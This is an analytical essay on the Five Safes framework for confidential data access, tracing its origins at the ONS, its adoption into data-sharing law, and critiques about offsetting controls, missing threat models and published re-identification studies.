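# Criticisms of the Five Safes framework and of its use in data-sharing law

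## The Five Safes and how they entered law

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding how researchers and other outsiders may use confidential data. It splits the decision into five dimensions: the project, the people who will work on it, the setting they will work in, the detail left in the data, and the outputs they will publish. Felix Ritchie devised it at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) in the winter of 2002–03 to describe a single research laboratory. Statistical offices, data archives and health-data services in many countries now use it to describe their access arrangements, and three parliaments have built public-sector data-sharing laws around it. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) calls it the default framework for governing confidential data. Critics from computer science and privacy law think it is unfit for that role.

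### Why detailed data is hard to share

Researchers want microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than totals and averages. A published table allows only the comparisons its publisher chose. With microdata, researchers can build any table they need or fit statistical models to the individual records.

The same detail makes people identifiable. De-identification means removing or altering details so that people in the data are no longer reasonably identifiable. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes, usually by linking it with other information. Deleting names often doesn't prevent re-identification, because an unusual combination of ordinary facts can single a person out. *Five Safes*, the 2016 working paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton that first described the framework in detail, gives the example of a 109-year-old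 man living in Brussels.

A recent case shows why custodians worry. In April 2026, records from UK Biobank, a large British health-research resource, appeared for sale on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba. Accredited institutions had obtained the records legitimately, and someone then misused them. The records carried no names or dates of birth, but Jefferson and Smith warn in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (2026) that a buyer might still re-identify participants by combining the records with other data.

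Locking all the data away would also do harm, because governments use this kind of data to evaluate drugs, schools and benefit changes, and it does the most good when many people can use it. However, public bodies usually collect it under an explicit or implied promise of confidentiality. Historically, they either anonymised the data or had users sign confidentiality agreements; failing that, they made researchers visit a secure facility. Desai and colleagues point out that anonymising data assumes users cannot be trusted to help protect it, whereas relying on signed agreements assumes they can. They add that, in their experience, data owners tended to focus on one issue, such as the law or the IT system, and had no common language for discussing the rest.

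### The five dimensions

*Safe projects* covers purpose, law and ethics. The typical question is whether the project is an appropriate use of the data. A data custodian (the public body that controls a dataset and decides whether to share it) can ask expert assessors to examine a written justification for each study.

*Safe people* concerns whether users can be trusted to handle the data properly. The usual control is compulsory training. Desai and colleagues trusted it more than threats of prosecution, partly because they knew of no national statistical office that had criminally prosecuted a researcher for misusing data.

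Under *safe settings*, the custodian asks whether the place and the technology limit unauthorised use. The strongest control is a secure research environment, a physical or remote facility where approved users may analyse data but not remove it.

*Safe data* concerns the risk of disclosure in the records themselves, and whether they hold more detail than the project needs. To reduce the risk, a custodian can give a person's region instead of their district. It can also enforce *k*-anonymity, which requires every combination of chosen identifying characteristics in the data to match at least *k* records. An intruder who knows only those characteristics about someone then has at best a 1-in-*k* chance of picking the right record.

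*Safe outputs* concerns whether the results researchers publish could reveal information about a particular person or firm. A table of turnover by town and industry reveals a firm's turnover if that firm is the only one in its cell. Staff at a secure facility can check each table before releasing it, for instance against a rule that every cell must contain at least ten units.

Differential privacy offers a more exact control over data and outputs. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a custodian releases. In the original version, changing one record may multiply the probability of any given result by at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Custodians usually meet the limit by adding random noise, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) treats differential privacy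 as a quantitative standard for parts of the data and outputs dimensions, which leaves projects, people and settings to other controls.

Desai and colleagues say that a custodian should first consider each of the five dimensions alone, then all five jointly. For example, when deciding whether researchers may use a certain dataset for epidemiology, the custodian should judge whether the purpose is proper, assuming that every other necessary condition can be met. They argue that this judgement should not depend on the facility, because the ethics of the study do not change with the computer it runs on. If the joint assessment then finds no suitable facility, the proposal fails, but the judgement about its purpose stands.

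The word "safe" can confuse readers because in ordinary speech a thing is either safe or not, whereas Desai and colleagues write that "'safety' is a measure, not a state". A file that scores very low on safe data may still be acceptable inside a locked facility. A custodian can adjust the level of control on each dimension, which is why one Australian data archivist likened the set to a graphic equaliser.

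### From one laboratory to a common vocabulary

In 2002 the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 still governed access to the ONS's business data. Its drafters had considered only aggregate tables, so each arrangement for outside researchers took long legal negotiation. At the start of 2003 the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual research data centre where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework of four dimensions, which were projects, people, settings and outputs. It had no dimension for data because the centre existed to give access to highly detailed records. The ONS came to need one when it wanted the framework to describe its whole range of releases, including open files. Green and Ritchie record that safe data had been added by 2008, while Desai and colleagues date the addition to 2007.

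For years people called the framework the "VML security model", after the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The current name came from New Zealand in the early 2010s, but accounts differ on who coined it. Desai and colleagues credit an unknown New Zealander whose Google search in 2013 paired Ritchie's name with the phrase "Five Safes". *Using the Five Safes*, a page on the framework's own website, credits Statistics New Zealand, the country's statistical office and the earliest adopter.

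Academic groups in Britain and the United States took up the framework from 2005. The statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway now formally describe their research data centres in its terms, as do Eurostat and the German central bank. France's secure data centre applied the framework to its existing arrangements to make them easier to compare with those abroad. Green and Ritchie found 2 references to the Five Safes in the academic literature for 2014 and 96 for 2022. At first, organisations mainly used the five headings to explain systems they had already built. Only in the last decade or so have they commonly used them to design new ones.

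### One dataset, three releases

Green and Ritchie illustrate the framework by imagining a custodian releasing the same dataset in three ways: on the internet for anyone, as a download for licensed users, or in a secure research environment. The table gives the level of control they assign to each dimension, with their examples.

| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
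| Open file | None | None | None | None | Very high (full anonymisation) |
| Licensed download | Some (online application) | Some (licence) | Some (online guidance) | None | High (e.g. little geographical detail) |
| Secure research environment | High (application with human review) | High (compulsory training) | High (isolated environment) | High (staff review every output) | Minimal (de-identification only) |

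With the open file, the custodian cannot control who uses the data or why, so all the protection must come from the data itself. With the licensed download, the custodian has some confidence in the users but cannot see what happens on their machines. It removes a good deal of detail beforehand because some users will make mistakes. In the secure environment, staff remove direct identifiers such as names and leave most of the rest, relying on the other four dimensions to keep the use safe.

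The entries are matters of judgement. Bailie and Gong rate similar kinds of release but fill in the open-file row differently, with low control over data and very high control over outputs, reasoning that a file released straight to the public is itself an output. Both ratings lead to the same practical advice, but the boundaries between dimensions are loose enough that careful authors can place the same protection under different headings.

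Access to 2021 census records for England and Wales is more restricted when the records are more detailed. The Office for National Statistics published a teaching file that anyone may download under an open licence. It covers 1 per cent of people (604,351 records), with 19 variables in low detail and geography no finer than regions, or Inner and Outer London. Users who register with the UK Data Service and accept its licence can download a 5 per cent sample with 89 variables and the same broad geography. A second 5 per cent sample has finer geography, down to areas of at least 120,000 people, but coarser categories for other variables. The Office for National Statistics' *Census 2021 Individual Secure Microdata Sample* (2025) covers 10 per cent of people, about 6.2 million records, with 189 variables and geography down to the local authority. Only accredited researchers with up-to-date training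 may use it, for accredited projects, and the data may not leave the controlled environment.

Sampling itself protects against identification, because a person whose combination of traits is unique in a 1 per cent file may share it with several people in the other 99 per cent. An intruder who finds a match therefore cannot be sure it is the right person. The ONS measured what proportion of the unique records in its samples were also unique in the full census, and limited that proportion to keep matches sufficiently uncertain. It also dropped households of more than eight people from the licensed household sample after finding that they raised the risk above what it would accept for a downloadable file.

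### What the authors claim for it

A statistician at the ONS had to decide that eight people was an acceptable household and nine was not. The framework did not produce that limit or any of the other figures, and its five headings only showed where the decision belonged. Its creators acknowledge this. *The 'Five Safes'*, a 2017 conference paper by Ritchie, presents the framework as a way to structure thinking about data access. Green and Ritchie describe it as "a framework for thinking" that does not explicitly state a solution, and as an empty structure by design.

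Green and Ritchie also acknowledge that a custodian can use the framework badly. In their mock example, a manager dispenses with ethics review because only trusted friends will get the data, and leaves the detail in because nobody in the office could spot an acquaintance. That manager has considered the dimensions and is, in their words, "using the Five Safes, but not necessarily to good effect". One UK government organisation declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. They blame such cases on the implementation. That defence is harder to rely on when a statute requires officials to apply the five headings before releasing people's records than when the framework is only a planning aid.

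### Codification

Legislators had a reason to like an empty structure. Under principles-based regulation, the law states the outcomes to be reached and leaves the means to those regulated, so that parliament need not rewrite it whenever the technology changes. Green and Ritchie call the two ideas "natural bedfellows". Three statutes followed within six years:

- **2016, South Australia.** The Parliament of South Australia's *Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016* received assent on 8 December and lists all five "safes" by name.
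- **2017, United Kingdom.** The Digital Economy Act 2017 (DEA) put research access to public data on a footing of accreditation, meaning advance approval by a regulator, without using the framework's name.
- **2022, Australia.** The federal Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 (DAT Act) recast the five dimensions as "data sharing principles", after the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended the approach in 2017.

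The scales changed when South Australia put them into law. Section 7 calls the five "trusted access principles". For four of them, an agency must assess the purpose, recipient, setting or output as "appropriate" after considering a list of factors. The safe data principle is stricter. It requires the agency to de-identify personal information unless one of seven exceptions applies, though one exception covers any purpose that de-identified data cannot serve if asking for consent would be impracticable. Before sharing, the agency must be satisfied that the use is appropriate "in all the circumstances", which leaves room for an overall judgement. The South Australian Treasury's *Sharing public sector data* has since described the duty more rigidly, telling agencies to share only if the recipient meets all the criteria. This comes close to treating each dimension as a pass-or-fail test, a reading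 that the framework's creators had tried to correct.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) wrote the most direct criticism of the framework, *Not fit for Purpose*, while the federal bill was still in draft. They argue from computer security practice, where a designer begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and can do, and which attacks the system must withstand. Cryptographers, for example, rate a key of a given length as secure until a certain date against a certain level of attacker.

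They object first that strong control in one dimension cannot be relied on to make up for weak control in another, because a failure in one, above all in the choice of people, can undo the rest. They also object that a custodian can work through all five questions without identifying a potential attacker or estimating that attacker's chances of success. Finally, they argue that because the framework does not define how safe is safe enough, an organisation can declare its data safe even when the people in it have no protection from re-identification.

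## Offsetting weakness in one dimension with strength in another

Offsetting means accepting weak control in one dimension because control in another is strong. Much of the framework's practical value comes from this. A statistical office that refused to offset would need strict controls in all five dimensions for every release, and could never publish an open census file, because nobody vets the people who download one. Culnane and colleagues therefore attack the framework's central use when they deny that a custodian can offset weakness in one dimension with strength in another.

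### The graphic equaliser

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), in *Five Safes framework* (2021), tells custodians to treat the dimensions as adjustable levers. It calls tight control of all five counterproductive, because the extra restrictions bring no matching gain in useful data. It advises custodians to settle people, projects, settings and outputs first, then decide how much detail to remove from the records, and to adjust the other four if the result is too coarse for research. The ABS follows this approach in the DataLab, its secure research environment, where it keeps detail that it removes from downloadable files.

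Custodians can also make trade-offs between other pairs of dimensions. Desai and colleagues suggest that if a facility can withstand most hacking, its owner may give researchers only minimal training. The choice often depends on cost. Anonymising a file is largely a one-off expense, whereas the cost of checking outputs rises with each user. Anonymisation is therefore the cheapest way to protect a file with a huge number of users, but supervision may be cheaper if only a few specialists need the file.

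McEachern, an archivist, compared the Five Safes to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo that each raise or lower one band of frequencies. Listeners judge the overall sound, and many arrangements of the sliders sound good. Desai and colleagues make the same point with restaurants: a kebab van and a Michelin-starred restaurant differ greatly on taste, price and convenience, yet both can provide a successful meal.

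The two sides disagree about whether the framework's dimensions, such as people and settings, can be adjusted independently, like the treble and bass on a stereo.

### The house of cards

Culnane and colleagues prefer to compare the Five Safes to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down some or all of the rest. They contrast the framework with "defence in depth", the computer security practice of layering protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. Layers help only if whatever defeats the first does not also defeat the second. To test whether the five dimensions meet that condition, they imagine a user the custodian has not thoroughly vetted and try to compensate by strengthening each of the other controls in turn.

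Culnane and colleagues first consider the setting. A locked room with supervised terminals would offer strong protection, but custodians admit only well-vetted people, so this user would never get in. The realistic alternative is a remote environment, which prevents downloads but still has to display the records. A dishonest user can capture the screen and use software to turn the images back into data. A criminal who has taken over an honest user's computer sees the same screen. Even in the locked room, a determined person can memorise some of the data. Culnane and colleagues cite earlier work on an ONS system for linking records, where they say an analyst's memory and the usual tools could have been enough to target an individual.

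The custodian might instead insist on a more carefully defined project. But it learns about the project from the applicant, and a dishonest applicant can describe an acceptable study and then do something else. Banning the user afterwards does not undo the harm. An honest applicant's plans can also change, for example if a company without access offers to collaborate and link the records to its own. Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), in *Consultation Response: Data Availability and Transparency Bill*, describe a breach that a custodian might never discover, in which an approved organisation uses shared data to build an AI model for targeted advertising, then deletes the data and keeps the model.

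Removing more detail from the data limits what a user can leak, but Culnane and colleagues argue that most techniques for doing this, including *k*-anonymity, depend on the custodian guessing correctly what an intruder already knows. Extra suppression or noise makes the file less useful, and nobody can say with confidence how much protection it adds. They make an exception for differential privacy when a custodian uses it to release aggregate statistics, but say that the custodian then no longer needs the Five Safes.

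Finally, the custodian can tighten its checks on outputs. Outside the most secure environments, the user produces the outputs and decides what to publish, so the quality of the check depends on the user. Where staff review every table, they see only what the user submits, so they are unlikely to catch someone who has copied records off a screen.

These four attempts fail to different degrees. Project review and output checks give almost no protection against a user who lies. A remote environment gives some, and a locked room gives much more, because a thief can take only a few memorised facts. Reducing the data depends least on users' honesty, which is why statistical offices can publish open files to people they know nothing about. Culnane and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a failure in the people dimension could undermine all the others.

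They also overstate their criticism of project review when they ask how someone who proposes an unsafe project could still count as a safe person. The question implies that the review adds nothing once the custodian has vetted the applicant, but an honest, well-trained researcher can propose a study that has no public benefit or is illegal.

Even with those corrections, the argument exposes a problem with the offsetting that defenders recommend. Ritchie treats the statistical controls as residuals, to be settled once people, purpose and setting are in place, and the ABS gives similar advice about the data. A custodian who follows this advice restores detail to the records because it trusts the users and the setting. It then relaxes the control that works best against a dishonest user and relies on controls that work less well. Ritchie's reason is that data exist to serve researchers, who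 often cannot answer their questions with less detailed data, and this may justify accepting the risk from dishonest users.

### Independent questions and independent failures

Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues have built a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard. But the example of the poorly vetted user holds even without an absolute standard, provided that the custodian could have vetted the user better and the same user can get round a second control.

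On that second point, Green and Ritchie agree with their critics. Independence, they write, is "one of the few things the Five Safes are very definitely not". They illustrate this with a simplified case in which only people and settings matter. Someone who trades one off against the other assumes that

safe use = *f*(people, setting),

where *f* is some rule for combining two separate quantities. Green and Ritchie say that the true relationship is

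safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people),

where the vertical bar means "given". How likely users are to make a mistake depends on the computer system in front of them, and how well the system's controls work depends on the users' training. Nobody knows the values that would go into either side.

They add that the scales are not continuous. Moving from a licensed download to a secure facility changes the kind of risk as well as the amount. The custodian worries about what happens to downloaded data on a machine it cannot see, whereas in a facility it worries about what a user might carry out or publish. No slider position lies halfway between the two. This is a fair point, and it counts against the equaliser as much as against any formula.

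Critics had good reason to think that the framework assumed its dimensions were independent. In their 2016 paper, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton headed one passage "Precept 1: Dimensions are independent" and called this independence essential to the framework's usability. The ABS describes the dimensions as "independent but related". Bailie and Gong call them "related yet independent" and explain that a change in one need not affect the others.

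Most of the apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "independent". Desai and colleagues meant that a custodian can answer one question at a time. When Culnane and colleagues deny that the dimensions are independent, they mean that the controls do not fail separately. Both can be true, because a custodian can assess two controls separately even if one malicious insider could help an attacker get past both.

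Green and Ritchie therefore accept the critics' premise but draw a different conclusion. They argue that because the controls interact in ways nobody can quantify, custodians should rely on informed judgement and distrust formulas. They object that anyone who speaks of "trade-offs" is assuming that the controls are independent. Yet they praise the ability to "dial up or dial down controls", and a custodian who turns one control down because another is up has made a trade-off, even if it hasn't quantified it.

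Their answer is the joint assessment, in which the custodian asks, for instance, whether its assumptions about training still hold given the computer system it has designed. This is the right question, but the framework offers no method for answering it. One of Green and Ritchie's own examples shows how the answer can go wrong. Bleninger and colleagues found in 2011 that statistical results from remote systems could disclose confidential information, and suggested restricting the outputs. Ritchie later argued that the researchers were the real problem and that controls on people might work better. Training may well be the better control for a careless researcher, but a dishonest one could break the promise that the custodian had accepted in place of a restriction.

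How much this matters depends on why users break the rules. Desai and colleagues report that the great majority of errors by academic users are mistakes. Offsetting works much as its defenders hope against mistakes, because a system that blocks downloads also blocks careless ones. The next largest group is researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient but have no wish to identify anyone. They can still defeat two controls at once. Desai and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions frustrate users and encourage them to look for ways around the rules. Stricter settings may therefore weaken the people dimension.

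The interaction between dimensions can also help the custodian. Desai and colleagues say that researchers who understand the reasons for the rules can work in a more tolerant environment, which gives them less reason to evade the rules. Culnane and colleagues themselves observe that regular audits make users more trustworthy, because temptation depends on the chance of getting caught. If the interaction can either help or harm, a custodian has to find out which it does in its own system.

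### What dependence does to the numbers

The effect can be large. Suppose that 2 per cent of users of a remote research environment are dishonest, that its controls fail 5 per cent of the time, and that records leak only when the controls fail for a dishonest user. If dishonesty and failure are independent, the chance that a given user leaks records is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If dishonest users look for gaps and defeat the controls 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a leak becomes 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent, which is twelve times as high. Among 10,000 users, the custodian should expect 120 leaks instead of the 10 it had planned for.

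The custodian might not notice the difference from its records, because the overall failure rate is still 5 per cent if the controls fail for 60 per cent of dishonest users and about 3.9 per cent of honest ones. The custodian would also learn little about the failure rate among dishonest users by testing the system with ordinary staff.

Suppose next that the custodian offsets weaker vetting by paying for better controls. The weaker vetting doubles the share of dishonest users to 4 per cent, and the better controls halve the ordinary failure rate to 2.5 per cent. The controls prevent accidental failures but not deliberate ones, such as photographing the screen with a phone.

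| Invented arrangement | Dishonest users | Controls fail for them | Chance of a leak per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, independent failures | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Original, dishonest users seek gaps | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Looser vetting and better controls, independent failures | 4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Looser vetting and better controls, dishonest users seek gaps | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |

If failures are independent, the strength exactly offsets the weakness and the risk stays at 0.1 per cent. If dishonest users look for gaps, the same decision doubles the risk from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent, although a custodian who multiplied the average rates would calculate no change. Deterrence could reduce the risk. If audits in the original arrangement cut the dishonest share of users from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the chance of a leak would fall from 1.2 to 0.3 per cent, still three times the figure that assumes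 independence.

Tam's *On a disclosure probability statement for the 5 safes framework* (2021) applies multiplication of this kind to all five dimensions. The result is an upper limit on the probability of disclosure when all five controls are in place:

P(disclosure | all five controls) ≤ smallest P(disclosure | one control) × the risk ratios of the other four controls.

A risk ratio is usually the chance of an event with a measure in place divided by the chance without it, so a control that halves the risk has a ratio of 0.5. In another invented example, if the best single control leaves a 1 per cent chance of disclosure and each of the other four halves the risk, the limit is 1% × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 1,600. Tam proposes that a statistical office calculate the probability for every possible configuration of controls. It would then pick the one with the least control on data from those that meet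 its confidentiality requirements. This would make offsetting a calculation, and the office would again relax the controls on data first.

Green and Ritchie dismiss Tam's analysis because it assumes that the dimensions are independent. The objection is valid for the basic formula, but Tam anticipated it and proposes merging controls where the assumption fails. In the worked example, a custodian would treat vetting and the remote environment as a single control and estimate directly that 1.2 per cent of users will leak records, instead of multiplying 2 per cent by 5 per cent.

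Merging gives the right answer, but each merger removes a factor from the multiplication, and somebody must estimate the merged figure from evidence about how the controls fail together. If Culnane and colleagues are right that a dishonest user can get round settings, project review and output checks, the custodian has to merge all three with people, which leaves two controls, people and data, instead of five. The estimates would also be hard to make, since the dimensions have no common unit of measurement.

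### Offsetting risk with public benefit

In all these cases one control makes up for another. Custodians also allow more risk when a project is more valuable. Bailie and Gong say that writers on the Five Safes widely accept this kind of offsetting, in which great public interest can justify riskier choices in the other four dimensions. They point out that it makes no sense as risk assessment, because public interest does not reduce risk. If the same users run a cancer study and a marketing study in the same environment, records are equally likely to leak from both. The value of the cancer study matters only when the custodian decides whether that likelihood is acceptable.

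The projects dimension can be confusing because it covers both risk control and public benefit. A narrow purpose can reduce risk. The ABS may compare results from its DataLab with the original proposal, which makes it harder for a user who strays from the approved study to get the results out. The ABS also requires DataLab projects to have a public benefit, but this requirement does not prevent leaks. When a custodian rates a project "high", a reader cannot tell whether the custodian tightly controls how the data is used or merely expects the study to do a lot of good.

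Culnane and Rubinstein worried about this kind of offsetting in the draft Australian bill. The government's consultation paper acknowledged that some sharing might benefit the wider community at the expense of vulnerable groups, and told those assessing the public interest to explain how they had weighed the two. Culnane and Rubinstein inferred that sharing could go ahead despite such harm if the benefits were large enough. They feared that people who reported their own risks would be tempted to overstate the benefits. An exaggerated forecast of public benefit is much harder to catch than a failed control, which may leave a trace. The people whose records are at risk also may not be those who benefit.

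Bailie and Gong propose to solve the problem by reinterpreting the framework through contextual integrity, an account of privacy that judges a flow of information by whether it conforms to the legitimate social norms of its setting. Five things define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the people the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. A doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist under a duty of confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would violate the norms of medicine.

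They match these to the Five Safes. In a release to researchers, the statistical office is the sender and the "people" are the recipients. Data and outputs describe the type of information, and projects and settings supply many of the conditions. On this reading, the custodian judges whether the whole arrangement is appropriate and can properly consider public benefit in doing so. Bailie and Gong say this offers a way to "sidestep" the difficulty of adding up risks across the five dimensions, whether or not Culnane and colleagues are right that one weak point can ruin the whole.

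The change has some advantages. It stops custodians from recording a social benefit as though it were a security measure. It also gives them methods for finding out what the public will accept, such as surveys that ask people to judge different versions of an imagined release. And it draws attention to the fact, missing from the five headings, that the body assessing the release is usually the body that wants to make it.

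It does not remove the need to estimate risk. Suppose a survey finds that people approve of researchers using their health records if the chance of a leak is around 0.1 per cent, and disapprove if it is above 1 per cent. The custodian cannot learn from the survey which figure describes its own system. In the worked example, the answer depended entirely on how vetting and the remote environment failed together. Bailie and Gong themselves say that a statistical office has an ethical duty to limit disclosure risk while supplying data for the public good. An office cannot know whether it has met that duty without some estimate of the risk.

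Dishonest users pose a further difficulty. Bailie and Gong model the flow of data from the office to approved researchers and the flow of results to the public. A leak is a third flow, from an approved researcher to someone who was not approved. People can agree that the first two flows are proper and the third is improper, but still disagree about how likely the first is to lead to the third.

### Gates and forbidden combinations

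Several authors have proposed limits on offsetting, and some would require one dimension to be satisfied before the others are considered. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* (2020), suggest starting with the project. They had noticed that most of the concerns raised in Australia's public consultation were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and what stops an agency from reusing data it obtained for something else. They see no reason to take a project further unless the custodian can define its scope, users and duration and show that its likely benefits outweigh its costs and reasonable risks. Once the purpose is approved, the custodian treats people, settings and outputs as means of carrying it out, and decides the level of detail in the data last.

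A gate of this kind prevents the crudest abuse of offsetting, in which a custodian approves a pointless or unethical project because the computer system is secure. It works less well when the test is whether the benefit outweighs the risk. The custodian cannot estimate the loss of privacy until it knows who will use the data, where, and in how much detail, and it considers those questions only after the gate. In practice it would have to give provisional approval and compare benefit and risk again at the end, when it could still accept weak controls because the benefit is large. The gate also does little to stop a dishonest applicant, who can write a proposal that passes.

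Green and Ritchie report that Groos and van Veen (2020) also put the project first and would add a separate "safe law" dimension, arguing that legal compliance is an absolute requirement that no other control can offset. Green and Ritchie object that project review already covers the law, and that modern data protection statutes combine several kinds of control and avoid absolute standards. Their objection is a good reason not to examine the law first and in isolation, since lawfulness may depend on the security of the setting. But it does not show that lawfulness is a matter of degree, because a statute can require a custodian to weigh many factors and still treat a release as either lawful or unlawful.

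Boniface and colleagues (2022) take a different approach, which Green and Ritchie also describe. They look for "red lines", combinations of controls that a custodian may not use. For example, data released without restriction must be fully anonymised. They also treat the lack of an ethical basis as a red line by itself. This turns part of the framework into minimum conditions that a custodian must meet however strong its other controls are. The UK Digital Economy Act similarly attaches separate accreditation to several of the dimensions.

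Red lines on combinations address the problem that Culnane and colleagues identified better than a project gate does, because they apply to controls that fail together. Their argument would support a rule against giving lightly vetted users remote access to detailed records, however worthy the project and however strict the output checks. The custodian could still offset weakness with strength in other cases, for instance by accepting unknown users for a file that has lost nearly all its detail. Under such a rule, some honest researchers would lose access or have to travel to a supervised room.

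Other bodies have instead listed the combinations they allow. Green and Ritchie report that Statistics Canada has been mapping which users may have which data, and that McEachern has proposed "safe groups", sets of controls that would automatically count as safe for a given class of use. Approving a whole combination avoids assuming that its parts work independently, provided someone has tested them together. Even with only three levels per dimension, there would be 243 combinations, far too many to test, but a custodian that offers an open file, a licensed download and a secure environment has to test only those three.

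## The missing threat model

To test a combination of controls, a custodian has to decide what the controls should withstand. Security engineers record that decision in a threat model. Culnane and colleagues object that the Five Safes framework does not require one.

They contrast this with the way cryptographers rate keys. The crudest way to read an encrypted message is to try every possible key, and a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, but would need about 165 trillion years to try every 112-bit key. A key's rating therefore depends on the attacker's computing power, and it needs a date because computers get faster and somebody may find a quicker attack.

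Culnane and colleagues use the example of a cyclist to make a similar point. A safety check would cover the helmet, the lights, the bell, the state of the bike and the rider's skill. However, the greatest danger is a distracted or drunk driver, and the cyclist can reduce that danger only by thinking about the route, the traffic and the time of day. For a data custodian, the equivalent of the driver is an outside dataset that someone could link to the records.

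Green and Ritchie say the framework is already about reducing risk, since a custodian should identify the risk factors and ask whether each control meaningfully reduces them. A careful custodian would do that, but the framework has no step for listing the risks, so a less careful one can go straight to the controls.

### What the five questions leave out

The typical questions that Green and Ritchie list for the five dimensions are mostly about legitimate users and what they might get wrong, such as whether they are likely to follow procedures and whether staff would notice their mistakes. A custodian could answer all the questions without considering:

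- who would want to identify someone in the data, and why
- what that attacker already knows, and which other datasets they could obtain
- how much time, money and skill they would spend
- how many attempts they could make before anyone noticed

Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed.

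Suppose a custodian holds hospital records in a remote research environment, and an approved researcher wants to know whether a neighbour has had psychiatric treatment. The researcher knows the neighbour's age and suburb, and the week an ambulance came. The search takes a few minutes and no special skill. A custodian who has written this scenario down can test it by counting the records that match those three facts and checking whether staff reviewing the logs would notice the search.

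A custodian who used only the five headings might record that the researcher had completed training, the study was worthwhile, the environment blocked downloads, the records contained no names and staff checked every table. Even if all of this were true, the neighbour would have no protection, because the researcher could simply read the neighbour's record on the screen.

Some people close to the framework accept this point. The *Anonymisation Decision-making Framework* (2016) is a British guide that Green and Ritchie call "a re-badged version of the Five Safes". Its basic premise is that custodians cannot guard against re-identification without "a clear idea of what it is you are guarding against", so they need to study the people and other data around a release as well as the release itself.

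### Curious insiders, determined insiders and outsiders

Culnane and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker, and different controls work against each. The most ordinary is the curious insider, an approved user who looks up a friend, a neighbour or a partner. This person wants an easy answer and does not want to get caught, so regular audits are a strong deterrent.

A determined insider intends to misuse the data and will accept some risk to do it. Vetting catches some of these people, but intelligence agencies vet their staff far more thoroughly than any data custodian could, and some still betray them. A custodian that wants to guard against such insiders has to limit how much data any one user can see or take out.

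The outsider takes over an honest user's computer. The custodian never vetted, trained or approved this person, so its checks on people and projects give no protection. Protection depends instead on the security of the user's machine and how much the research environment will display on it. A remote environment does help against the simpler crime of laptop theft, because the data file is not stored on the researcher's laptop.

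A single rating for "safe people" hides these differences. If a custodian responds to a poor rating by adding a day of training, the training will probably reduce mistakes and may discourage some curious users. It will do little to stop a determined insider, and nothing to stop an outsider unless it covers computer security.

### Approval at a single moment

Culnane and colleagues also criticise the framework for treating risk as fixed at the moment of approval. A user's motives can change, for instance when a trustworthy researcher gets into a custody dispute. Old records also become easier to link as other organisations publish or leak datasets and researchers find better methods.

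A release of public transport records in Melbourne shows how a privacy assessment can go out of date within months. In January 2018, Public Transport Victoria assessed the privacy risk of giving travel-card records to a data science competition. OVIC's *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), an investigation report by the state's privacy regulator, criticises the agency for never revisiting that assessment. After the assessment, the planned release grew from one year of records to three, and the agency added codes showing what type of concession card each traveller held. The agency's governance team had told staff to reassess the risk if the project changed.

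Reassessing is more useful to a custodian that still controls the data. In a secure research environment, a custodian can remove a variable or close an account on the day it learns of a new threat, but it cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. The competition's organisers took the Melbourne records off their website after the event, but one participant then put the full dataset on a blog, where it stayed until January 2019. A custodian that publishes an open file therefore has to consider future attackers, who will have datasets that do not exist yet.

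The Five Safes does not prevent a custodian from reassessing. The Australian Computer Society has proposed a further dimension, "safe lifecycle", to cover archiving and changes in sensitivity over time, while Green and Ritchie would rather deal with these matters within the existing five. Either way, staff who return to an old assessment need a specific claim to check, such as that an intruder would need to know ten of a person's journeys. If the assessment records only that the data are safe, they have to start again.

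### What the re-identification studies tested

The critique of the Five Safes cites three earlier studies of failed or flawed de-identification, which Culnane and Rubinstein wrote with their University of Melbourne colleague Vanessa Teague. Two examined open releases made without the framework. The third examined a technique used on data that had stayed inside a secure environment.

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published the Medicare and pharmaceutical billing records of a tenth of the population on an open website, with medical claims going back to 1984. The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed the rarest items and shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks. For *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague took details of well-known people's childbirths, operations and sports injuries from Wikipedia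 and news stories, then looked for matching records. Their 43 searches found 7 unique matches, of which they thought 3 or 4 were probably right.

A 10 per cent sample should contain only about four of any 43 people, so the searches may have found nearly all of the 43 who were in it. The researchers had chosen people with well-documented lives, so the result does not measure the risk for an average patient. They also tested whether larger date shifts would have helped. With the two-week shift, more than 55,000 women had a unique combination of birth year and children's birth dates. A 28-day shift still left 30,000 unique, and a 90-day shift left over 9,000, although a change that large would have spoiled many studies of pregnancy.

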